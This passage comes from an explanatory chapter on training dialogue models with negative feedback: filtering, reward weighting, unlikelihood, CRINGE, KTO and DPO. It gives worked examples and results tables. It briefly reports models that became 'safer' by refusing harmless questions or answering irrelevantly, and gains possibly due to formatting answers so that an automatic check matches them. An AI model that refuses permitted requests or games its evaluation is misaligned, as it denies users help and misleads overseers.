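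Snell and colleagues trained models on four million Reddit comments, with a reward of 0 for a harmless reply, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. A model that imitated all the comments averaged −3.51, and one that imitated only the harmless comments averaged −0.74. ILQL, trained on both harmless and toxic comments, scored 0.0, the highest possible. A filtered model can still produce toxic text because it learned such text in pretraining, and filtering removes the toxic examples without training the model to avoid them.

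Some of ILQL's lead may come from the adjustable strength of its critic rather than from its use of bad examples. Filtering or tagging trains a model to match the frequencies of good replies in the data, while a developer can raise $\eta$ to push ILQL's model well past those frequencies. However, ILQL needs three networks during training and two in use, and training took about twice as long as ordinary imitation in these experiments.

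Sodhi and colleagues had more success using ILQL to rank replies than to write them. When it chose among candidates from the imitation-trained model on ABCD, 28.5% of the chosen replies earned the reward. Choosing by the filtered model's probabilities gave 26.6%, and choosing by the tagged model's gave 25.7%. On TaskMaster the tagged model ranked about as well as ILQL, with 44.2% against 43.9%. A critic trained on bad replies can therefore be useful even if the developer doesn't change the model that writes the replies.

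### Collecting new replies as the model improves

Filtering and tagging both depend on good replies already in the data. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, address this by repeatedly adding new texts. The current model writes texts under the top label, a scorer rates them, and the program sorts all the texts collected so far into equal-sized groups by reward. The model then trains on all the groups, with each text labelled by its group and a KL penalty applied, before writing the next batch. As the model improves, the top group fills with better texts.

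Lu and colleagues tested Quark on text continuation rather than dialogue. They trained a GPT-2 model, using an automatic toxicity detector to score its outputs and dividing them into five groups by score. For each test prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5% with Quark and to 4.4% with PPO. Perplexity, measured with a larger model as a rough guide to fluency, rose from 11.31 to 12.47 with Quark and to 14.27 with PPO.

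They also asked whether the lower groups were necessary, which is close to a direct test of bad examples.

| Training data and label | Chance of a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups, each with its label | 3.5% | 12.72 |
| Best group only, with the top label | 1.4% | 21.92 |
| Best group only, no labels | 14.6% | 14.19 |

Training on the best group alone, with the top label kept, removed more toxicity but damaged the writing. The proportion of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. On this account, the bad texts mainly supplied ordinary language that the model could learn from without repeating their faults. The version without labels complicates this explanation, because it kept more of its fluency and removed much less toxicity. A label that never changes carries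 no information about quality, so it is unclear why dropping it made such a difference.

Sodhi and colleagues tried the same loop on dialogue, using 20% of the ABCD dataset. The loop did about as well as tagging fixed data in the early passes and better after the fifth pass, but they compared the two methods only on this dataset.

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues later replaced Quark's arbitrary symbols with words such as "nontoxic" and "very toxic", whose meanings the model had already learned in pretraining. The chance of a toxic continuation fell to 0.4%, compared with 1.8% for Quark when measured with the same updated detector. For dialogue, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on requests from a public dataset of helpful and harmful exchanges, with GPT-3.5-Turbo assigning one of four labels to each reply. After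 20 rounds, the number of replies labelled harmless and very helpful had risen by 49%, and the number labelled harmful had halved. A version that used numbers as labels also became less harmful, but partly by refusing questions or giving irrelevant answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo both labelled the training data and judged the outcome, so the dialogue result shows that the model learned this judge's labels but is weaker evidence of what users would prefer.

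Free-form comments worked badly as labels. A model trained to summarize forum posts using GPT-3.5-Turbo's written criticism scored 2.82 with a reward model, no better than its 2.89 before training. Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory criticism of the same summary. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) also trains on written comments, first using a fixed set and then new comments on the model's own replies. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that models trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

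### Weighting replies by their scores

Filtering treats a reply that barely passes the same as an excellent one. Developers can instead multiply each reply's loss by its reward, so that a reply scored 0.9 counts three times as much as one scored 0.3. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) derives this method from the goal of raising the average reward.

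Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the data and $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. The new model's average reward equals the average of $r \cdot u$ over the old data. For any positive $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$. If no reward is negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + C,$$

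where $C$ does not depend on the new model. The right-hand side is reward-weighted imitation plus a constant, so training raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. Filtering is the special case in which every reward is 1 or 0.

The guarantee is tight only near the starting point. If a reply's probability has not changed, both sides of $u \ge 1 + \log u$ are 1. If it has grown tenfold, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3.3. Qin and Springenberg (2025) correct for this drift by also weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, kept between 0.2 and 1.8. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes and tests their method.

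Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of weighting conversations by reward when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ReFit uses the reward as the weight, so the model still imitates poor conversations, but more weakly. SWiFt subtracts the average reward for the same question from each conversation's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Conversations with below-average rewards therefore get negative weights, and training makes them less likely.

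In each conversation, a scripted user asked the model a question, encouraged it to think harder, and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o scored each conversation as a whole, and all the methods used the same recorded conversations for training. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning.

| Question set | Before training | Filtering | ReFit | SWiFt |
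|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 37.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 27.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 36.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA (science) | 49.6 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 20.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MathDial (math tutoring) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Weighting beat filtering on most of these sets, in several cases by about ten points. Without written reasoning, the advantage nearly disappeared on some of them, and on ARC filtering scored 79.7% and SWiFt 77.8%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to keeping information that a threshold discards.

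Comparing ReFit with SWiFt gives better evidence about the effect of negative samples, because both used the same conversations and scores. On five of the six sets, their results were within about three points of each other, and each result had a standard error of about two to four points. On the sixth, MathDial, SWiFt did much better, but GPT-4o rated its conversations lower than ReFit's, at 1.88 out of 10 against 2.38. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weights, because standardizing also changes how much each question counts.

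GPT-4o's ratings also raise a doubt about the large gains over the untrained model. On MMLU, SWiFt more than doubled the share of correct answers, but its overall rating, which was the reward in training, was 5.59, compared with 5.87 before training. The scores were also close, at 6.42 and 6.57, when GPT-4o rated only whether the model had chosen the right answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stating the final answer in a form that the automatic check could match.

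Negative weights also make training riskier. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that imitating good replies keeps training stable because a probability cannot rise above one. Training with a negative weight has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely.

Developers who avoid negative weights still have to decide how much of the bad material to keep. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from the Qwen Team, tests this on coding agents, whose long sessions mix good and bad steps. The team used a model to label each stretch of an agent's work as positive, neutral or negative, based on users' reactions. An agent trained to imitate everything equally solved 41.8% of tasks, averaged over three software-repair tests. Dropping the negative stretches reduced this to 37.2%, and giving them half weight reduced it to 35.1%. Only a weight of 0.8 helped,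 raising the score to 44.4%. Removing whole sessions that had failed or that users had abandoned brought no significant gain.

A stretch of work that annoys a user can contain many sensible steps, so deleting it removes useful examples. But keeping it with any positive weight trains the model to repeat the mistake. The Qwen Team therefore also trained a model to be less likely to produce the negative stretches while continuing to imitate the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the three tests, this model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation and about 55% for the best reweighting.

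## Lowering the probability of replies marked as bad

Filtering removes the reply "Refund denied." from the shop's training data, and tagging puts a label in front of it, but neither method directly lowers the reply's probability. Several loss functions do, using only the reply and its bad mark. Nobody has to write a better answer to the same complaint, so these losses suit a shop whose customers only click a thumbs-down button. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) introduced this kind of training for dialogue models, to prevent malicious replies and stock replies that a model gave too often. However, a bad mark rules out one reply without showing what the model should write instead.

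### Three losses on one token

Suppose the shop's model has written "Refund" and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 of being "denied", 0.3 of being "issued" and 0.1 of being "sent". The supervisor has marked "Refund denied." as bad. Let $b$ be the bad token, "denied", and let $p_v$ and $z_v$ be the probability and score of any token $v$.

*Reversed imitation* flips the sign of the imitation loss, so training lowers $\log p_b$, the log probability of the bad token. *Unlikelihood* raises the probability of writing anything other than the bad token. *CRINGE* ("contrastive iterative negative generation") picks an alternative token $a$ and trains the model to score it above the bad one. The push on a score is the negative slope of the loss with respect to that score, so a negative push lowers the score.

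| Method | Loss | Push on the bad token | Push on another token $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed imitation | $\log p_b$ | $-(1-p_b)$ | $p_v$ |
| Unlikelihood | $-\log(1-p_b)$ | $-p_b$ | $p_v\,p_b/(1-p_b)$ |
| CRINGE | $\log(1+e^{z_b-z_a})$ | $-p_b/(p_b+p_a)$ | $p_b/(p_b+p_a)$ for $a$, otherwise 0 |

The first row follows from the softmax, where the slope of $\log p_b$ with respect to $z_v$ is $\mathbf{1}[v=b]-p_v$. By the chain rule, the unlikelihood pushes are those in the first row multiplied by $p_b/(1-p_b)$, which is 1.5 when $p_b$ is 0.6. For CRINGE, the slope of $\log(1+e^{d})$ is $e^{d}/(1+e^{d})$, and $e^{z_b-z_a}$ equals $p_b/p_a$.

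As in the earlier imitation example, the next table adds the full push to each score and applies the softmax again.

| Method | Pushes on denied, issued, sent | Probabilities after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed imitation | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| Unlikelihood | −0.60, +0.45, +0.15 | 0.36, 0.51, 0.13 |
| CRINGE, with "issued" as the alternative | −0.67, +0.67, 0 | 0.31, 0.59, 0.10 |
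| CRINGE, with "sent" as the alternative | −0.86, 0, +0.86 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.30 |

Under the first two losses, most of the removed probability goes to the token that was second most probable. Reversed imitation lowers the probability of "denied" by 0.16, and 0.14 of that goes to "issued". If the second most probable token had been "refused", training would mostly have replaced one bad reply with another. CRINGE has the same weakness, because it samples its alternative from the model's most probable tokens. In this example it would pick "issued" three times out of four.

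The losses differ most once the bad token has become unlikely. The table below gives the size of the downward push on "denied", with "issued" always three times as likely as "sent", averaged over CRINGE's choice of alternative.

| Probability of "denied" | Reversed imitation | Unlikelihood | CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

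Reversed imitation makes its largest updates on tokens the model already almost never writes. These updates never stop, so they keep changing parameters that other replies depend on. With unlikelihood training and CRINGE, the updates shrink toward zero as the bad token's probability does.

Fading doesn't solve a second problem, which is that bad replies consist largely of ordinary words. If the model gives the full stop after "denied" a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood pushes the full stop down by 0.9 and "denied" by only 0.6. Developers therefore mix these losses with ordinary imitation of good replies, which pushes the harmless words back up. (Shared wording also matters in DPO, which can lower the probability of the chosen reply along with that of the rejected one.)

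### Unlikelihood against repetition and contradiction

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop models repeating themselves. The task was continuing Wikipedia articles, not dialogue. When the imitation-trained model always chose the most probable token, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. A program found the negative samples by marking words that had already appeared in the text and phrases that the model had repeated. Training against both reduced the repeats to 5.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.64 to 26.72.

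At each position, Welleck and colleagues added the unlikelihood loss to the imitation loss for the recorded word. In the shop's case, if the recorded word is "issued" and the two losses have equal weight, together they push "denied" down by 1.20, "issued" up by 1.15 and "sent" up by 0.05. Imitation alone would have pushed "issued" up by 0.70 and "sent" down by 0.10.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that training with this combination will lower the correct token's probability when the penalized token is very likely, because doing so makes the slope smaller. But training moves scores against the slope and does not minimize the slope itself. In the formula, training always pushes the correct token's score up, and the push grows as the bad token becomes more likely.

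Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to conversation. In long answers to questions, penalizing repeated phrases cut their share from 61.7% to 5.5%, and human judges preferred the new answers. A second penalty targeted words that the model used more often than people do. The most common words made up 49.1% of the imitation-trained model's output and 40.0% of human text. The strongest penalty lowered the model's share to 39.9% but raised its perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

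In their third experiment, Li and colleagues used contradictions as negative samples. They took pairs of chat sentences labelled as compatible or contradictory, trained the model to imitate the compatible ones and applied unlikelihood to about 110,000 contradictory ones. Before this training, the model gave "I love running" a lower perplexity than "I despise running" after a speaker had said they didn't like running. It preferred a neutral sentence to a contradictory one in only 18% of test cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the model gave contradictions a high probability because they share many words with the sentence they contradict.

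After training, the model preferred the neutral sentence in 78% of cases. The average perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of neutral sentences rose only from 36.7 to 39.4. The effect was weaker in full dialogues, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 and the model preferred the neutral sentence in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%. These tests measured how the model ranked sentences from the dataset, so they don't show how often it contradicted itself in its own replies.

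### CRINGE and its three experiments

In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested models on replies the models had generated. For each token of a bad reply, their program takes the model's five most probable tokens, leaves out the bad token if it is among them, and draws one of the rest according to its probability. It then applies the CRINGE loss to the scores of the bad token and the drawn token. For good replies, the program trains the model by ordinary imitation.

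After training, the model writes new replies to the training prompts. A classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labels these replies, and the model trains again on the original data plus the newly labeled replies. The second round therefore includes mistakes that the model still makes after the first. Two rounds were enough in these experiments.

Adolphs and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot to avoid toxic replies to toxic comments, and then to avoid contradicting earlier parts of a conversation. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe or free of contradiction. F1 measures how much the words in the chatbot's replies overlap with those in human replies in ordinary conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reranker leaves the chatbot unchanged and uses a classifier to choose among its candidate replies. Director gives the network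 a second output, which rates each possible next token as good or bad.

| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Replies without contradiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

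The safety result overstates the benefit of the second round, because the classifier that scored the test had also labelled the new training replies. Adolphs and colleagues repeated the test with an unrelated toxicity detector. On that measure, the starting model scored 77.2%, unlikelihood 93.8%, two rounds of CRINGE 99.9% and Director 100.0%. CRINGE still improved on the starting model, but its lead over unlikelihood was about half as large as in the original test, and its lead over Director disappeared. A safe reply can also be a poor one. In one example, the trained model answered an obscene message by expressing sympathy and asking whether the user had any pets.

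The third experiment used FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk and Search), a collection of conversations in which crowd workers talked to chatbots that could search the web and marked each of about 39,000 replies as good or bad. Adolphs and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on these marks and measured F1 against replies written by people. The starting model scored 14.9 and the reranker 16.0. The other three methods were within 0.3 points of each other, with the best version of Director and unlikelihood both at 17.5 and CRINGE at 17.8 after either one or two rounds of training. On topics absent from the training data, unlikelihood scored 18.5 and CRINGE scored 18.4 after one round but 17.8 after two. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused this drop.

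All these methods improved on the starting model, but they also used good examples that weren't in its training data. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the good examples alone, so it can't show how much the bad ones contributed.

FITS also includes users' explanations of what was wrong and the replies they would have preferred. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, used these to train a second model that rewrites bad replies as good ones. Training the chatbot to imitate the rewritten replies improved it, and also training it with Director to avoid the original replies improved it further. Unlike a bad mark, a rewritten reply shows the chatbot what to say instead, but the rewriting depends on useful criticism. A complaint like "You are talking nonsense!" helps to identify a bad reply but doesn't suggest a better one.

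### BlenderBot 3x and marks from real users

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the first three and a half months of data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The data contained about 228,000 conversations, but users had marked fewer than 5% of the chatbot's replies, and crowd workers judged that 53% of the replies marked as nonsensical were good.

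To remove unreliable users, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on part of the marks and compared its predictions with the rest. They dropped all marks from users whose marks differed from the predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining marks matched crowd workers' judgments on 82.0% of test replies, up from 80.7% without the filter. Adding about 23,000 marks from crowd workers raised the match rate to 89.2%. They then used a reward model trained on both kinds of marks and on safety data to label every reply the chatbot had given, including the unmarked ones.

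The table below compares ways of using this material on a 3-billion-parameter version of the model. All rows include the same public dialogue data, and F1 measures overlap with replies from members of the research lab.

| Replies added from the website | Judged good by the reward model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All the chatbot's replies, imitated | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' own marks: good imitated, bad penalized with CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.22 |
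| Reward model's marks: good imitated, bad left out | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Reward model's marks: good imitated, bad penalized with CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The fourth and fifth rows give a comparison missing from the earlier CRINGE experiments. Imitating only the good replies produced nearly all the improvement in the reward model's rating. Training against the bad replies as well added 0.1 points to that rating and 0.84 points to F1. Xu and colleagues report one result per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the F1 gain would remain if the experiment were repeated. The fifth model also had more training data, since it used both the good and the bad replies.

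Training against bad replies failed when the model had too few examples of what to write instead. Xu and colleagues added the chatbot's unsafe replies as negative samples and then tried several ways of teaching it a safe alternative. The last column gives the percentage of safe replies in the most hostile conversations.

| Added safety training | Judged good | F1 | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
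| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies penalized | 71.3% | 12.27 | 64.8% |
| One fixed polite refusal, imitated | 39.7% | 13.82 | 99.4% |
| Varied refusals that name the topic, imitated | 87.7% | 15.59 | 99.4% |
| Varied refusals, imitated in unsafe conversations and penalized in safe ones | 90.4% | 17.18 | 99.6% |

Penalizing the unsafe replies made the model only slightly safer and often incoherent. Training it to imitate a refusal made it safe, but it then refused in harmless conversations too. Penalizing these unnecessary refusals helped correct the problem, because the model already had plenty of good replies for harmless conversations, and the probability taken from the refusals could shift to those replies.

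For the full 175-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of CRINGE. Crowd workers judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. They also improved the labelling along the way, adding rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so the later gains don't come only from repeating the same procedure. When the final model was put on the website, users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

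### KTO and the fading push

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from separate good and bad marks, but it compares the model with a frozen reference model $\pi_0$. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $d = \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ be the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. The losses are

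$$L_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - d)), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(d - z_0)),$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of good and bad replies.

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. The program computes it by pairing replies with the wrong prompts and averaging their $d$, with a minimum of zero. If training simply raises the probability of all kinds of text, $z_0$ rises too, and the $d$ of a good reply does not increase relative to it.

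For a bad reply, the slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\lambda_U\beta s(1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(d-z_0))$. KTO's gradient is therefore the gradient of reversed imitation multiplied by a single weight for the whole reply. The weight is greatest when $d$ equals $z_0$ and shrinks as $d$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. If training has halved the probability of every token in a 100-token bad reply, $d$ is about −69. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at zero, the weight is then 0.4% of its maximum.

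The push to lower a bad reply's probability also fades when the reply has become much more likely than it was before training. Such a reply may have been marked bad by mistake, so ignoring it can protect the model from noise. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it may also be a difficult example that the model needs to learn from.

One test of how much fading matters replaced $\sigma$ with a straight line, which leaves plain imitation of good replies and reversed imitation of bad ones. On reasoning tests, not dialogue, this lowered the score from 52.6% to 6.1% on a mixed set of difficult tasks and from 53.5% to 42.0% on school mathematics. These drops fit the three-token example, in which reversed imitation keeps lowering the bad token's probability even when it is already close to zero.

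For open-ended requests, Ethayarajh and colleagues marked the chosen reply in each preference pair as good and the rejected one as bad. GPT-4 judged KTO's replies to be about as good as or better than those of DPO, which trained on the intact pairs. To check that KTO didn't depend on the pairing, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's replies to the dataset's own good replies in 63.1% of cases, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so KTO clearly worked without pairs, but its lead over DPO in this test is uncertain.

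In another trial, they discarded 90% of the good replies, kept all the bad ones, and gave each remaining good reply about 13 times the weight of a bad one. KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full data. They generally recommend giving good replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. On the mixed reasoning tasks, halving the weight of good replies reduced the score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

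*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues more broadly that bad marks are inherently more informative than preferences. It claims that errors such as a false statement or a contradiction are distinct and checkable, while what makes one reply better than another depends on the user and the situation. It also claims that prohibitions narrow the range of possible replies until most of those left are acceptable. The paper cites mathematical reasoning experiments in which penalizing only wrong answers worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning, and explains that the removed probability goes to answers the model already gave a reasonable probability.

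That explanation agrees with the three-token example, but it also shows that the argument holds only when the plausible alternatives are good, which they weren't in BlenderBot's unsafe conversations. Cheng also cites KTO's heavier weighting of losses as support, but KTO weights good and bad replies equally by default, and its recommended settings favour the good ones. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and these are much of what people want from a dialogue model.

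### Marks on parts of a long session

When most steps in a long session were sensible, a single bad mark for the whole session penalizes them along with the mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* adapts KTO to coding agents by marking smaller units. Its data came from about 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers worked with a coding assistant. A judge model used the engineers' reactions to label 76.6% of the assistant's responses neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Positive labels were rare because satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request.

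In Span-KTO, a span is the agent's work on one user request. The method sums the changes in log-probability over the span's tokens to get $d$, and uses a running average of $d$ over recent spans as the reference point. It applies the KTO losses to positive and negative spans and trains the model to imitate neutral ones.

Dropping the negative spans or halving their weight had made ordinary imitation worse, which the Qwen Team attributed to losing the useful material in them. Span-KTO doesn't imitate those spans either, yet it beat both ordinary imitation and the best reweighting on all five of the team's tests, so losing the useful material can't fully explain the earlier results. Span-KTO may make the mistakes less likely while its comparison with the reference model limits the damage to ordinary code and wording.

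The gain varied widely between tests. On an internal software-engineering test, the share of solved tasks rose from 14.8% with ordinary imitation to 28.1% with Span-KTO. On a test of following instructions within a code repository, ordinary imitation scored 62.3%, reweighting 67.0% and Span-KTO 67.4%, so lowering the probability of the negative spans added almost nothing there. On repair tasks that the Span-KTO agent failed to solve, a judge model rated its efficiency 34.5% higher and its communication 26.5% higher than those of the imitation-trained agent, with fewer pointless retries and clearer accounts of what had gone wrong.

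## Learning from pairs of better and worse replies

Training on a bad mark for "Refund denied." makes that reply less likely but doesn't specify which reply should become more likely. A preference pair supplies a better reply to the same complaint, such as "Refund issued." Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used loss that trains on such pairs without a reward model. It is derived from a model of how people choose between two replies and a formula for the best model under a KL penalty.

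### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every reply has a hidden reward, and that the chance of someone preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same one used in KTO's losses. If two replies have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Conversely, if supervisors pick the polite reply over the rude one in 73 of 100 comparisons, its reward is higher by 1. Training a reward model infers rewards from choices in this way, adjusting the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

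Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. The formula also reduces all of a supervisor's reasons to one number. A supervisor who prefers a long, careful reply to a short one may value the care or the length, and the pair is consistent with both explanations.

### The best model under a KL penalty

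Suppose the rewards are known, and the goal is the highest average reward after the KL penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_0$. At the best model, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the result, so the quantity $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ must be the same for every reply. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

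where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is an exponential tilt: the best model multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

The shop's imitation-trained model is rude one time in ten. If polite replies get a reward of 1 and rude ones get 0, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 we multiply the polite share of 0.9 by $e^2$, or about 7.39, to get 6.65, and leave the rude share at 0.1. Dividing the rude share by the total of 6.75 gives a rudeness rate of about 1.5%. With $\beta$ at 5, the rate would fall only to 8.3%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, it would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

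Unlike filtering, the tilt never removes a reply completely, and it can't add one that the reference model gives zero probability. Computing $Z(x)$ directly would require summing over every possible reply, so methods such as PPO approach the best model gradually by sampling and scoring replies.

### Removing the reward model

DPO avoids the sampling by solving the tilt formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

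Any model is therefore the best one for some reward, and its probabilities determine that reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the shop example, the log-probability of a polite reply rose by 0.09 and that of a rude one fell by 1.91. These changes differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta = 0.5$ gives the reward difference of 1.

Bradley–Terry uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. As in KTO, $d$ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

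$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_{\text{chosen}} - d_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The program needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two existing replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that with almost no tuning it matched or outperformed existing ways of learning from human feedback, including PPO.

One update pushes the chosen reply up exactly as imitation would and the rejected reply down as reversed imitation would:

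$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(d_{\text{chosen}} - d_{\text{rejected}})\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big].$$

The upward push on the better reply and the downward push on the worse one share one weight, which starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap widens. Pairing also partly solves the problem that bad replies consist largely of ordinary words. "Refund issued." and "Refund denied." begin with the same token, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel. At the next position, the update raises the score of "issued", lowers that of "denied" by the same amount and doesn't change that of "sent".

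Whether the result matches the tilt depends on the data. If supervisors choose the polite reply in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2 (with $\beta$ at 0.5), which again leaves rudeness at 1.5%. But most datasets compare each pair of replies only once. A single comparison always gives a unanimous result, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, and the KL penalty in the derivation no longer limits the gap.

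### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. The table shows three cases with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the chosen reply is only about a seventh as likely as before training, yet the loss has fallen as much as in the row above. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen replies' average log-probability. The lost probability must go to replies outside the pair, and nobody has judged those replies.

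This couldn't happen if training adjusted each token's score separately, because every update would then raise the chosen token's score and lower the rejected one's. In a real network, the scores are linked. The network turns the conversation into a list of numbers, its internal state, and compares this state with a vector for each token to get that token's score, so changing the state changes every score at once.

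A simplified example uses one number for each token, placing "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The score is this number times the internal state. If training prefers "No" to "Never", it raises the state, since −1 is higher than −2. Raising the state by 1 has these effects:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
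| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

"Never" is a stronger refusal than "No", so a step from "Never" toward "No" is also a step toward "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model briefly to imitate the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

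| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

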